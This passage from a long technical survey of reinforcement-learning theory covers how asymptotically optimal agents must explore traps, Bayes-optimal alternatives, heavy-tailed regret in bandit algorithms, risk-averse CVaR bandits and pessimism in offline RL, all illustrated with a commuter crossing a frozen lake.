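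Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in this class, as long as a program can also calculate how the agent discounts later rewards. They start with a world in which going up always pays 0.5 and going down pays 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of down moves. They then construct a second world that is identical up to that point, but in which a long enough run of down moves afterwards unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run, so from then on it stays at least 0.25 below the best possible value.

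An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this problem by exploring less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it does so about 14 times in the first million steps and about 7 more times by the billionth.

### Agents that never stop exploring

In the version of posterior sampling that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent keeps each sampled hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. They prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the intuition that the agent rules out hypotheses that predict too little reward as well as those that predict too much, because it keeps earning more than the low predictions while it follows a better hypothesis.

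Leike and colleagues also show that this agent is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent can earn 0.5 per step by staying where it is. For every number $k$, it has a hypothesis under which a detour becomes worthwhile after step $k$, but the detour never does. Testing the detour at step 1000 rules out only the hypotheses with $k$ up to 1000, so there are always others under which another test is worthwhile. The agent therefore tests the detour infinitely often, and with a discount factor of 0.9, each test opens a gap of at least 0.045.

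They left open whether posterior sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it as such. The difference doesn't affect the argument below, because if the expected gap shrinks to zero, so does its average over time, which is enough for the proof.

BayesExp, another design by Lattimore and Hutter, is weakly optimal and explores in bursts. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount about its environment from a burst, it follows the most informative policy, regardless of reward. The threshold falls over time, but the bursts still become rarer because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty to resolve.

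Inq was the first agent proved to be strongly optimal in all computable environments. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, each planned to learn as much as possible. At each step, it follows an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. For a three-step expedition, the limit is 1/36. Because Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, it rarely completes a long expedition. But it always has some chance of completing one while there is something to learn. The proof requires that the agent not look further and further ahead as it ages.

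Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use a simpler method to get within any chosen margin of strong optimality. Their agent, AIQI, takes a random action with a fixed probability at every step. If the commuter does the same with probability 0.01 and has two actions, she is more likely than not to drive onto the ice within 139 mornings.

### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent can't avoid this kind of exploration. Suppose the commuter has crossed the lake $n$ times, where $n$ may be zero, and never crosses again. Everything she has seen is equally consistent with a world identical to the real one except that crossing number $n+1$ brings maximal reward forever. A program can count crossings, so that world is computable and the optimality guarantee has to cover it.

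In that world, crossing on any morning would give her a value of 1, but she takes the road and gets 0.5. Her value stays 0.5 below the optimum, so she isn't strongly optimal after all. A strongly optimal agent must therefore cross again, and the same argument applies after every crossing as long as she can still cross.

The full result, the "Try Everything" lemma, covers plans of any length. If a program can recognise a situation that recurs infinitely often, and a program can compute a plan, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent carries out that plan from that situation infinitely often. The proof for plans of several steps is by induction. An agent that completes all but the last step infinitely often is infinitely often one step away from an imaginary heaven, so it can't skip the last step every time.

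The theorem about destruction follows directly. Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent keeps carrying out this plan until it is destroyed. The probability that it survives $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, that is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 459. The probability approaches zero as $n$ grows, so with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. The same holds for any other event.

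Cohen and colleagues call the loss of access "incapacitation". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself. But access can also end harmlessly. If the town puts a fence around the lake, the commuter can no longer drown there but has lost very little. Under the theorem, the fence and a crippling accident both count as loss of access.

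The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. If the road already gave a reward of 1 forever, the imaginary world would offer nothing better. The commuter's road gives a reward of 0.5, so the assumption holds for her. A designer could avoid the theorem by giving the agent near-maximal reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues say this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They add that posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails. In their gridworld test, these agents kept exploring until they fell into traps.

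The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it requires the situation to recur regularly, taking up a share of all steps that doesn't shrink to zero. A lake that freezes every winter meets this condition. If the lake froze only in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a strongly optimal commuter would still have to cross, but a weakly optimal one could refuse forever because her losses wouldn't affect the long-run average.

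Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial than the known failure of low-regret agents in environments with traps, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret. Leike and colleagues had made the same point informally, noting that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain "hidden treasure".

### A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

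An agent does not have to try everything if its designer gives up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value over its whole future, averaged over its hypotheses. It experiments only when the expected benefit of what it learns outweighs the expected loss. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

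Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A familiar action always pays 0.5. An unfamiliar one pays 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 forever. The agent gives "0 forever" a probability of 1/2 and gives each starting step $i$ a probability of

$$w(i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

so the unfamiliar action already pays 1 at step 0 with probability 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent gets nothing now and 0.5 in every later step, the value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

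If the agent tries the unfamiliar action at step 0 and returns to the familiar one if it fails, the expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

This is more than the 0.5 it gets without exploring, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life. Now suppose that it tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "0 forever" to 102/103. Even if we assume that the action pays 1 immediately under all the remaining hypotheses, another try is worth at most

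$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

The agent therefore returns to the familiar action. That action always gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent learns nothing more and never tries the other one again. By the same calculation, one failed try at step 8 or later ends exploration for good. If the unfamiliar action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 101, the agent gets only half the possible reward from then on, although it considered any start that late very unlikely.

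A Bayes-optimal agent also takes traps into account. If thin ice leads to a reward of 0 forever and the ice has only a 10% probability of being thick, the agent stays on the road, as in the earlier lake example. But if that probability is 60%, crossing is worth 0.6 and the road only 0.5, so the agent crosses at once and has a 40% chance of ending up in the trap.

The agent's safety therefore depends on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter. The agent strongly believes that departing from a particular policy will bring a reward of 0 forever, so it never departs and never finds out whether it was right. This belief keeps the commuter alive if the policy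 is to take the road and the lake really is a trap, but if the policy is to take a slow side street, she wastes ten minutes every day for the rest of her life.

### How much the result means for real agents

One objection is that the guarantee covers too many worlds. A commenter in an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that these include universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that an agent that knew they wouldn't change could do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replies that we are only "pretty sure" they won't, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we must still either forgo knowledge or destroy ourselves.

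The objection does weaken the requirement that an agent try everything infinitely often. The proof relies on a world in which the hundredth crossing brings bliss after ninety-nine failures, and a designer can reasonably leave such worlds out. But the first crossing is enough to kill the commuter, and even a much smaller class of worlds makes that crossing necessary. Suppose the class contains only two worlds, one with thick ice and one with thin, and the agent can tell them apart only by crossing. An agent that never crosses falls short by 0.5 forever in the thick-ice world, so any agent with the guarantee must eventually cross in both.

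Another objection is that the theorem has no time limit. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ by picking at random from a hundred actions, one of which is fatal. It is certain to die eventually, but the probability that it dies within the first million steps is only about 13%, and that probability takes more than $10^{29}$ steps to reach one half. An agent that explores at the same rate but has only two actions, one of them fatal, has a 94% chance of dying within the first hundred steps. The theorem's claim about the limit holds for both agents, so a designer can't use it to predict how long a particular agent will survive.

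The guarantee has the same weakness, because asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how long an agent may perform badly. Leike and colleagues would prefer guarantees for a finite time, but think they are probably impossible in such general environments without more assumptions.

Many real programs also cannot meet the guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. For any such policy, a computable environment can predict the agent's next action and give a reward of 1 only if the agent does something else. Their proof leaves open whether a program that uses random numbers could succeed.

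Bayes-optimal planning is often impractical too. AIXI is uncomputable, and Kosoy notes that finding a Bayes-optimal policy when there are traps is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. Posterior sampling only has to find the best policy for one hypothesis at a time, but it never chooses an action that is second-best under every hypothesis. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Exactly one of $n$ other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. If the known arm gives 0.99, $n$ is 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known arm and gets 0.01 less per round than the best arm would give. A posterior-sampling agent tries about 50 of the other arms on average before it finds the best one. If the wrong arms were fatal, the posterior-sampling agent would have a 99% chance of dying on its first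 pull.

Another participant in the online discussion asks what weaker guarantee would still be useful without resorting to maximising expected value. Cohen's only suggestion is to require that the agent eventually do at least as well as a mentor. The participant suggests comparing the agent with the best algorithm in a class that excludes any algorithm that just picks the right answer, but can't find a suitable class. Even the class of fast algorithms includes one that chooses heaven by luck.

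## How often do rules with good average results do very badly?

Even in a bandit, where no action can trap the agent, a single run can go very badly. Expected regret doesn't show this because it averages over all possible runs. Suppose a hospital runs a trial only once, giving one of two treatments to each of 10,000 patients in turn. If its rule has a one in 10,000 chance of giving almost everyone the worse treatment, this adds only about one patient to the expected number who get it.

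### Regret with a heavy tail

Lai and Robbins proved that a rule that learns well for every set of arms must have expected regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and they found the smallest possible constant. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call a rule "optimized" if it attains this minimum. They prove that, for many kinds of reward, the regret $R$ of any optimized rule over $T$ rounds satisfies

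$$P(R > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of $x$ from a small power of $T$ up to a fixed share of $T$. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms approaches 1 as $T$ grows. The Cauchy distribution has the same kind of tail, which is so heavy that the distribution has no average. Here the tail is truncated because an agent can lose only so much in $T$ rounds.

Suppose the relation held exactly for regrets between 1 and 10,000. The average regret would be about 10, but regret would exceed 100 in 1% of runs and 1,000 in 0.1%. If the probability fell exponentially instead, with the same average, regret would exceed 100 in one run in 18,000 and would almost never exceed 1,000.

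The average of the squared regret grows roughly in proportion to $T$, even though the average regret grows only logarithmically. Information-directed sampling doesn't correct for this, because it squares the expected regret of a round rather than averaging the squared regret of whole runs.

### How early bad luck causes a bad run

Suppose patients' scores average 0.8 on the better treatment and 0.2 on the worse one, and vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. KL-UCB, an optimistic rule that fits its margins to the assumed shape of the rewards, gives each treatment the score

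$$\text{average so far} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the assumed standard deviation, $t$ the current round and $n$ the number of patients who have had the treatment. After one patient, the margin is at most 4.29 during a trial of 10,000. If the first patient on the better treatment scores below −4.09, its total stays below 0.2, and the hospital will probably never try it again. This has a probability of about one in two million.

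In a longer trial the margin grows, so the first score has to be worse. The probability of a score $z$ standard deviations below average falls roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$, which is about $1/T$ when $z$ is close to $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. The difference between the treatments makes the event rarer, by a factor that changes more slowly than any power of $T$, so the probability at 10,000 patients is one in two million rather than one in 10,000. The theorem describes how quickly the risk falls as trials get longer, so a hospital can't use it to calculate the risk in a particular trial.

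The opposite error, overrating the worse treatment, is much less dangerous. The hospital keeps using a treatment it overrates, and each new patient helps correct the estimate. It would stay wrong for the whole trial only if it got a number of lucky results proportional to $T$, and the probability of that is exponentially small. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the estimates of the inferior arms are almost always accurate, so the agent must have underrated the best one.

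Posterior sampling is vulnerable to the same bad luck. With a flat prior, if the better treatment's first score is −4.09, its posterior is centred at −4.09 with a standard deviation of 1. The agent returns to this treatment only if it draws a value above about 0.2 from that posterior. The probability of such a draw is 0.000009 for each patient, and the probability of at least one over 10,000 patients is about 9%.

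### When the assumed noise is wrong

If the hospital assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the real one is 2, KL-UCB abandons the better treatment after the same first score of −4.09. A score that low is 2.4 standard deviations below average, so its probability rises from one in two million to about one in 140.

In general, if the assumed variance is $\sigma^2$ and the real one is $\sigma_0^2$, Fan and Glynn prove that the tail falls like $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. When the real variance is larger than assumed, expected regret grows like a power of $T$ instead of a logarithm. If the error is slight, this may take very long to matter. If the real variance is 10% higher than assumed, regret grows like $T^{0.09}$, which is only 3.5 after a million rounds. If it is four times the assumed variance, regret grows like $T^{0.75}$, which is about 32,000 after the same number of rounds.

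The same problem arises if the agent wrongly assumes that successive rewards are independent. If half of each reward's deviation from average carries over to the next reward from the same arm, the tail for KL-UCB falls no faster than $x^{-1/3}$, even when the assumed variance is correct.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, simulated two arms with averages of 0.2 and 0.8 over 500 rounds. Always choosing the better arm earns 400 on average, and always choosing the worse one earns 100. When the agents assumed a standard deviation one-tenth of the real one, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule averaged 350 and posterior sampling 351. Under both rules, a cluster of runs had totals near 100. If these runs accounted for the whole shortfall from 400, they would be about one in six.

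### Which rules the theorems cover

The tail of $1/x$ applies to bell curves with a known variance and to many other continuous distributions, including rewards spread continuously between 0 and 1. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the tail is lighter, because a reward of 0 then has a positive probability, which is smaller for a better arm. A long run of zeros is therefore much rarer from the best arm than from the second-best. Suppose two treatments cure 50% and 40% of patients. For KL-UCB to neglect the better treatment for about $x$ rounds, that treatment must fail on all of its first $n$ patients, where $n$ is large enough that $0.6^n$ is below $1/x$. For $x = 1000$, $n$ is about 14. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $0.5^n$, or $x^{-1.36}$. But the exponent approaches −1 as the two cure rates get closer.

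*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards whose distribution has no assumed shape. It studies KL-inf-UCB, an optimistic rule that can be used when, for example, only the range of the rewards is known. The probability that the rule chooses the second-best arm more than $x$ times falls at least as fast as $1/x$. For the third-best arm, it falls at least as fast as $1/x^2$. Panda and Agrawal find the exact rate when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values. When rewards can fall anywhere in a range, their upper bound doesn't match the lower bound for all optimized rules, so the real tail may be lighter than $1/x$.

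The table lists the rules that each result covers.

| Result | Optimistic and related rules | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Glynn: tail of about $1/x$ for many continuous rewards | KL-UCB and any other optimized rule | Thompson sampling, where it is optimized |
| Fan and Glynn: exact tail, including for rewards of 0 or 1 | KL-UCB | None |
| Fan and Glynn: heavier tail when the assumed variance is too low | KL-UCB | Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors |
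| Simchi-Levi and colleagues: worst-case tail falls no faster than a power of $T$ | Standard UCB and successive elimination | Thompson sampling with Beta or Gaussian priors |
| Panda and Agrawal: upper bounds for general rewards | KL-inf-UCB | None |

In results that cover both optimism and posterior sampling, the two have the same kind of tail, so choosing at random doesn't protect a posterior-sampling agent from bad runs. Panda and Agrawal leave the tail of posterior sampling under general rewards to future work.

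Simchi-Levi and colleagues also prove a broader result about any rule whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ for each fixed set of arms. The worst-case probability that such a rule loses a fixed share of all possible reward cannot fall exponentially in any power of $T$. The result applies to information-directed sampling in any setting where its expected regret grows that slowly.

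### How more exploration helps

An agent can lower the risk by returning more often to arms that seem inferior. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB to explore $1+b$ times as much, which makes the tail fall at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. In the hospital trial, the ordinary rule gives the worse treatment to about 51 patients on average. Setting $b = 1$ doubles this to about 102, but reduces the probability of abandoning the better treatment after its first patient from one in two million to about one in 80 billion. Expected regret also stays logarithmic if the real variance is up to twice the assumed one. Fan and Glynn prove that any rule with a tail of $x^{-(1+b)}$ for every set of arms must have at least $1+b$ times the minimum expected regret.

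Simchi-Levi and colleagues widen the margins much more at the start. The usual margin is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, and they replace it with one proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{T\ln T}}{n}$$

For 10,000 rounds, the new margin is 100 times as wide as the old one after one try and ten times as wide after 100 tries. With the new margin, the probability of losing a fixed share of all possible reward falls exponentially in $\sqrt{T}$. The rule's worst-case expected regret still grows at nearly the best possible rate, but regret is no longer logarithmic when one arm is clearly better. With the simplest choice of constants, about 500 patients in the hospital trial would get the worse treatment.

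In the simulations, the new rule had hardly any very bad runs. Its best average was 393 with two arms, compared with 390 for the ordinary rule, and 371 with four arms, compared with 369. It could also explore too much, and with a larger margin its average with four arms fell to 310.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, work out the full trade-off between expected regret and the probability of a large regret. If a rule knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance and its expected regret grows like $T^\beta$ for each fixed set of arms, the lowest achievable probability of a large regret is roughly $e^{-T^\beta}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $\beta = 1/4$, $T^\beta$ is 10 for 10,000 rounds and 100 for 100 million.

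If the rule isn't given the run length $T$, the lowest probability it can achieve for a regret of $x$ is about $e^{-x^\beta}$, so moderately large regrets are more likely than when $T$ is given. In its first $x$ rounds, the rule has to allow for the run ending soon, so it can't explore as much as a rule that is given a large $T$.

In the worst case over all sets of arms, the trade-off also depends on how fast worst-case expected regret grows. If it grows like $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 1/2, the exponent can be no larger than about $x/T^{1-\alpha}$. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also construct rules that attain these limits, so very bad runs can be rarer under a rule with higher worst-case expected regret.

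### Why the same remedy is dangerous with traps

Exploring more makes a bad run less likely in a bandit, where bad runs come from giving up a good action too early, but it makes disaster more likely in an environment with traps, where the disaster comes from trying a bad action. Suppose the worse option in the trial were a route with a 1% chance per trip of trapping the commuter. An agent that takes it 51 times would have a 40% chance of being trapped, and one that takes it 500 times would have a 99% chance.

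The timing of exploration is also worse when there are traps. Extra exploration in a bandit is most useful at the start, because the agent can use what it learns for the rest of the run, but an agent that enters a trap at the start loses the most reward.

### Optimising the worst outcomes

Another approach changes what the agent is trying to maximise. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of an arm at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of its rewards:

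$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the reward that separates the worst share $u$ from the rest. Suppose the ice breaks by chance in 3% of crossings, and the commuter can always climb out. Crossing gives a reward of 1 if the ice holds and −10 if it breaks, so it averages 0.67, more than the 0.5 from the road. But the worst 5% of crossings consist of the 3% that fail and another 2% that succeed, so the CVaR at that level is (0.03 × −10 + 0.02 × 1)/0.05, or −5.6. With a loss of 1000 it is −599.6. Unlike value-at-risk, which stays at 1 in both cases, CVaR reflects the size of the loss.

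Posterior sampling can use this measure instead of the average. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) introduced two such methods for bounded rewards, one for continuous rewards and one for rewards with a fixed set of values. They were the first methods proven to attain the lowest possible long-run regret in CVaR bandits. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) gives a method for choosing among arms with bell-curve rewards under a limit on risk. The method also reports when no arm appears to meet the limit.

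*Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) proves a similar result for CVaR and any other continuous measure of risk. The agent keeps a list of the rewards from each arm. In each round it randomly weights the rewards on each list, calculates the CVaR of each weighted list, and chooses the arm with the highest result. The proof requires rewards spread smoothly over a range, so it doesn't cover a crossing whose reward is always either 1 or −10.

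These methods keep the commuter from settling on an arm that usually gives high rewards but sometimes causes a large loss, though they don't stop her from trying it. In Chang's version for bounded rewards, each list starts with one imaginary reward at the maximum, so an untried arm has the highest possible score. A commuter using this method will therefore cross the ice at least once, however cautious her measure of risk is.

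Rare losses are also hard to detect. If the ice breaks in one crossing in 1,000 and the loss is 1,000, the true CVaR at the 5% level is about −19. But after 100 crossings, there is a 90% chance that the ice has never broken and her list contains only good rewards.

CVaR bandits also don't remove the heavy tail of regret. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that such methods change the definition of the best arm, and Chang bounds only the expected regret under the new definition. The agent still returns to an arm that looks inferior only about $\log T$ times, so a few bad early rewards could make it neglect the arm with the best CVaR for most of a run.

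The measure also applies only to randomness in an arm's outcomes, such as ice that breaks on some days and holds on others. If the ice is always thin and the commuter can't climb out, she learns the arm's true CVaR on the first crossing but never gets to choose again.

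## Why does learning from fixed data call for pessimism?

A commuter who can't risk a single crossing could use offline reinforcement learning to learn from a log of other drivers' trips. Learning this way harms nobody, but the agent can't test its estimates before acting on them, and the actions with the highest estimates tend to be the most overestimated.

### How taking the maximum selects errors

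Suppose the average reward is 0.5 on the road and 0 on each of ten side streets. Individual rewards are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The log has 100 trips by road but only one down each side street.

The recorded average for the road will be close to 0.5. The best of the ten side-street trips will have a reward of about 1.54 on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least one beats the road. So a greedy agent, which picks the highest recorded average, will nearly always choose a side street. When it does, it will expect a reward of about 1.6 but get 0 on average.

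None of the eleven estimates is biased on its own. The bias comes from choosing the highest. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate the two sources of loss. Let $\mu(a)$ be the true average of action $a$, $\hat\mu(a)$ its recorded average, $\hat a$ the action the greedy agent picks and $a^*$ the best one. Then

$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat a) \le \big(\hat\mu(\hat a) - \mu(\hat a)\big) + \big(\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(a^*)\big)$$

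The second bracket averages zero because the truly best action doesn't depend on the log. The first bracket has a nonzero average because the agent picked $\hat a$ for its high estimate, and high estimates are often high partly by chance. Jin and colleagues call this a "spurious correlation" between the policy and the errors in the data.

The overestimate grows with the length of the plan. The agent values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action that can follow, so overestimating one step also inflates the value of the step before it. If the agent chose among ten such side streets at each step of a ten-step plan, it would overrate the plan by about 15.

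Some actions never appear in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the agent may then choose one of them just because its initial value estimate happened to be high. A neural network can also assign high values to unfamiliar actions, with no data to correct them.

An optimistic agent that can collect new data would take the overrated street, see the poor reward and lower its estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without new data, optimism only produces a policy that confidently chooses actions with little support in the data and fails when deployed.

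### Lower confidence bounds

A pessimistic agent compares actions by a value that each one probably exceeds. For a bandit with $k$ actions and $n(a)$ records of action $a$, this lower confidence bound is

$$\text{LCB}(a) = \hat\mu(a) - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{n(a)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some true average lies below its bound. With 11 routes and $\delta$ at 0.05, the margin is 0.33 for the road and 3.28 for a street with one trip. The road's bound is about 0.17, so a side street wins only if its single trip had a reward above about 3.46. That happens in about 0.3% of logs.

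*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof that this works. Let $V$ be the true value of a policy, $\hat V$ a pessimistic estimate that never exceeds it, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big(V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big) + \big(\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big) + \big(\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big)$$

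The middle term can't be positive because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated value, and the last term can't be positive because the estimates are pessimistic. The loss is therefore at most $V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)$, the amount by which the agent underestimates the best policy. The corresponding proof for an optimistic agent bounds regret by the error in its estimate for the policy it follows, and the agent corrects that error by acting. A pessimistic agent's error about the best policy is small only if the data happen to cover that policy.

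Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, extends the idea to episodes of $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step:

1. For each action in each state, the agent estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the data.
2. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.
3. It cuts off the result at zero and at the most reward still obtainable.
4. It picks the action with the highest result, takes that result as the state's value and moves back one step.

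For a finite number of states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses the penalty

$$\Gamma = \frac{C H \ln(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n$ counts the records of that action in that state. If $n$ is 0, the penalty is the same as for one record. With a large enough constant, it pushes the value of an unrecorded crossing down to zero, and the agent takes the road. The agent hasn't learned that the ice is thin. It avoids the lake only because nobody in the log drove there.

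### What the data have to cover

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss is at most

twice the total penalty that the algorithm would subtract, on average, along the path of the best policy:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1 + \Gamma_2 + \dots + \Gamma_H\big]$$

where $\Gamma_1$ is the penalty at the first step, $\Gamma_2$ the penalty at the second, and so on. Gaps elsewhere in the data don't matter. If the log covers the best policy's path well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded episodes. For decision processes that are linear in known features, they also prove that no method can improve on this by more than factors of the episode length and the number of features.

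Without pessimism, the guarantees reviewed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) need data that cover every policy the agent might choose. A pessimistic agent needs data that cover only the policy it is compared with, which the paper calls single-policy coverage. It can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, whether or not that policy is the best one.

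Suppose one side street has a true average of 1 but only four recorded trips. Its margin is 1.64, so its bound is usually far below the road's. The agent therefore usually takes the road. When it does, it loses 0.5 on every trip and has no way of finding out that the side street is better.

### Where optimism and greed do as well

Pessimism has no advantage at all by one common standard. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study agents that pick one bandit arm from fixed data by the highest value of

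$$\hat\mu(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

A negative $\alpha$ makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it greedy and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. They prove that every choice of $\alpha$ within the usual confidence margin has nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret. The worst case is hard because the data contain too few records of the least-sampled arm, and no method of analysis can make up for that shortage.

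On particular problems, the better rule depends on which arms the data cover. Pessimism does well if they cover at least one good arm, while optimism does well if they cover all the arms worse than some good one, because the agent can then rule those out and choose from the rest. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did better when the policy that collected the data had mostly pulled a good arm, and optimism did better when it had rarely pulled the good ones.

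Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is more common. If a random half of ten arms has plenty of records and the other half has one each, pessimism has a lower regret bound than optimism with probability at least 99.6%. With two arms, the guaranteed probability is only 50%. They also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. Pessimism is close to optimal under a different standard, which allows more regret when the value of the best arm is hard to predict from the data.

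These comparisons assume that every arm's average lies between 0 and 1, so a wrong choice loses at most 1. They therefore leave out the best reason for pessimism on the lake, which is that being wrong about a route with no records can be fatal for the optimist but not for the pessimist.

### From conservative Q-learning to current methods

Early practical methods built pessimism into the training of neural networks. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes two of them. Clipped double Q-learning, from 2018, trains two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, directly lowers the estimated values so that an unrecorded action can't keep a high value by accident. Other methods from around 2020 learned several models of the environment and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagreed.

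Later methods often avoid rating unrecorded actions. Implicit Q-learning, for example, estimates how good the best recorded actions are in each state without rating any others. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026) presents a method that, when added to implicit Q-learning, raised the total score on a set of simulated walking and running tasks from 692.4 to 756.9. These tasks come from D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets, where a random policy scores 0 on each task and an expert scores 100.

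Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, go further and drop the penalties. They start with a two-armed bandit in which the data cover only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough penalty, a pessimistic agent pulls that arm for all 100 rounds. Once deployed, their Bayesian agent briefly tries the other arm, then settles on the better one. This loses a little reward if the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

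The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and plans for the best average result across them. It limits overestimates by simulating very long runs, often of several hundred steps. For a run of $m$ steps, it adds up $m$ simulated rewards and an estimate of all later rewards. That final estimate is the part most prone to overestimation, and discounting shrinks its weight as $m$ grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.90 after 10 steps but 0.08 after 256.

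On 12 D4RL datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, while conservative Q-learning averaged 61.6 and VIPO, the best pessimistic method in the comparison, averaged 83.6. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with medium-quality, narrow data. Adding a penalty raised its score on one of those 15 from 54.2 to 105.8. In mazes, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other model-based method.

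Trying the unseen arm in the bandit can lose at most a few rounds' reward, but trying an unseen option near a trap is dangerous. On the lake, a Bayesian agent would weigh the risk properly if its models included the right hazards. But if the log contains no crossings, all 100 models' predictions about the ice are guesses, and it's possible that none of them predicts a trap.

Pessimism changes an agent's choices only if the agent underrates some actions more than others. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study a simulated arm that trains in four orientations and must then work in any other. They prove that, under certain conditions, even extreme pessimism does no harm in this task if it is equal across rotated versions of the same situation, while mild but uneven pessimism can make the arm fail. In practice, gaps in the data cause the unevenness. Designers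 can correct it by training the agent to act the same way in equivalent situations, though that would be a mistake on a lake where the two shores only look equivalent.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

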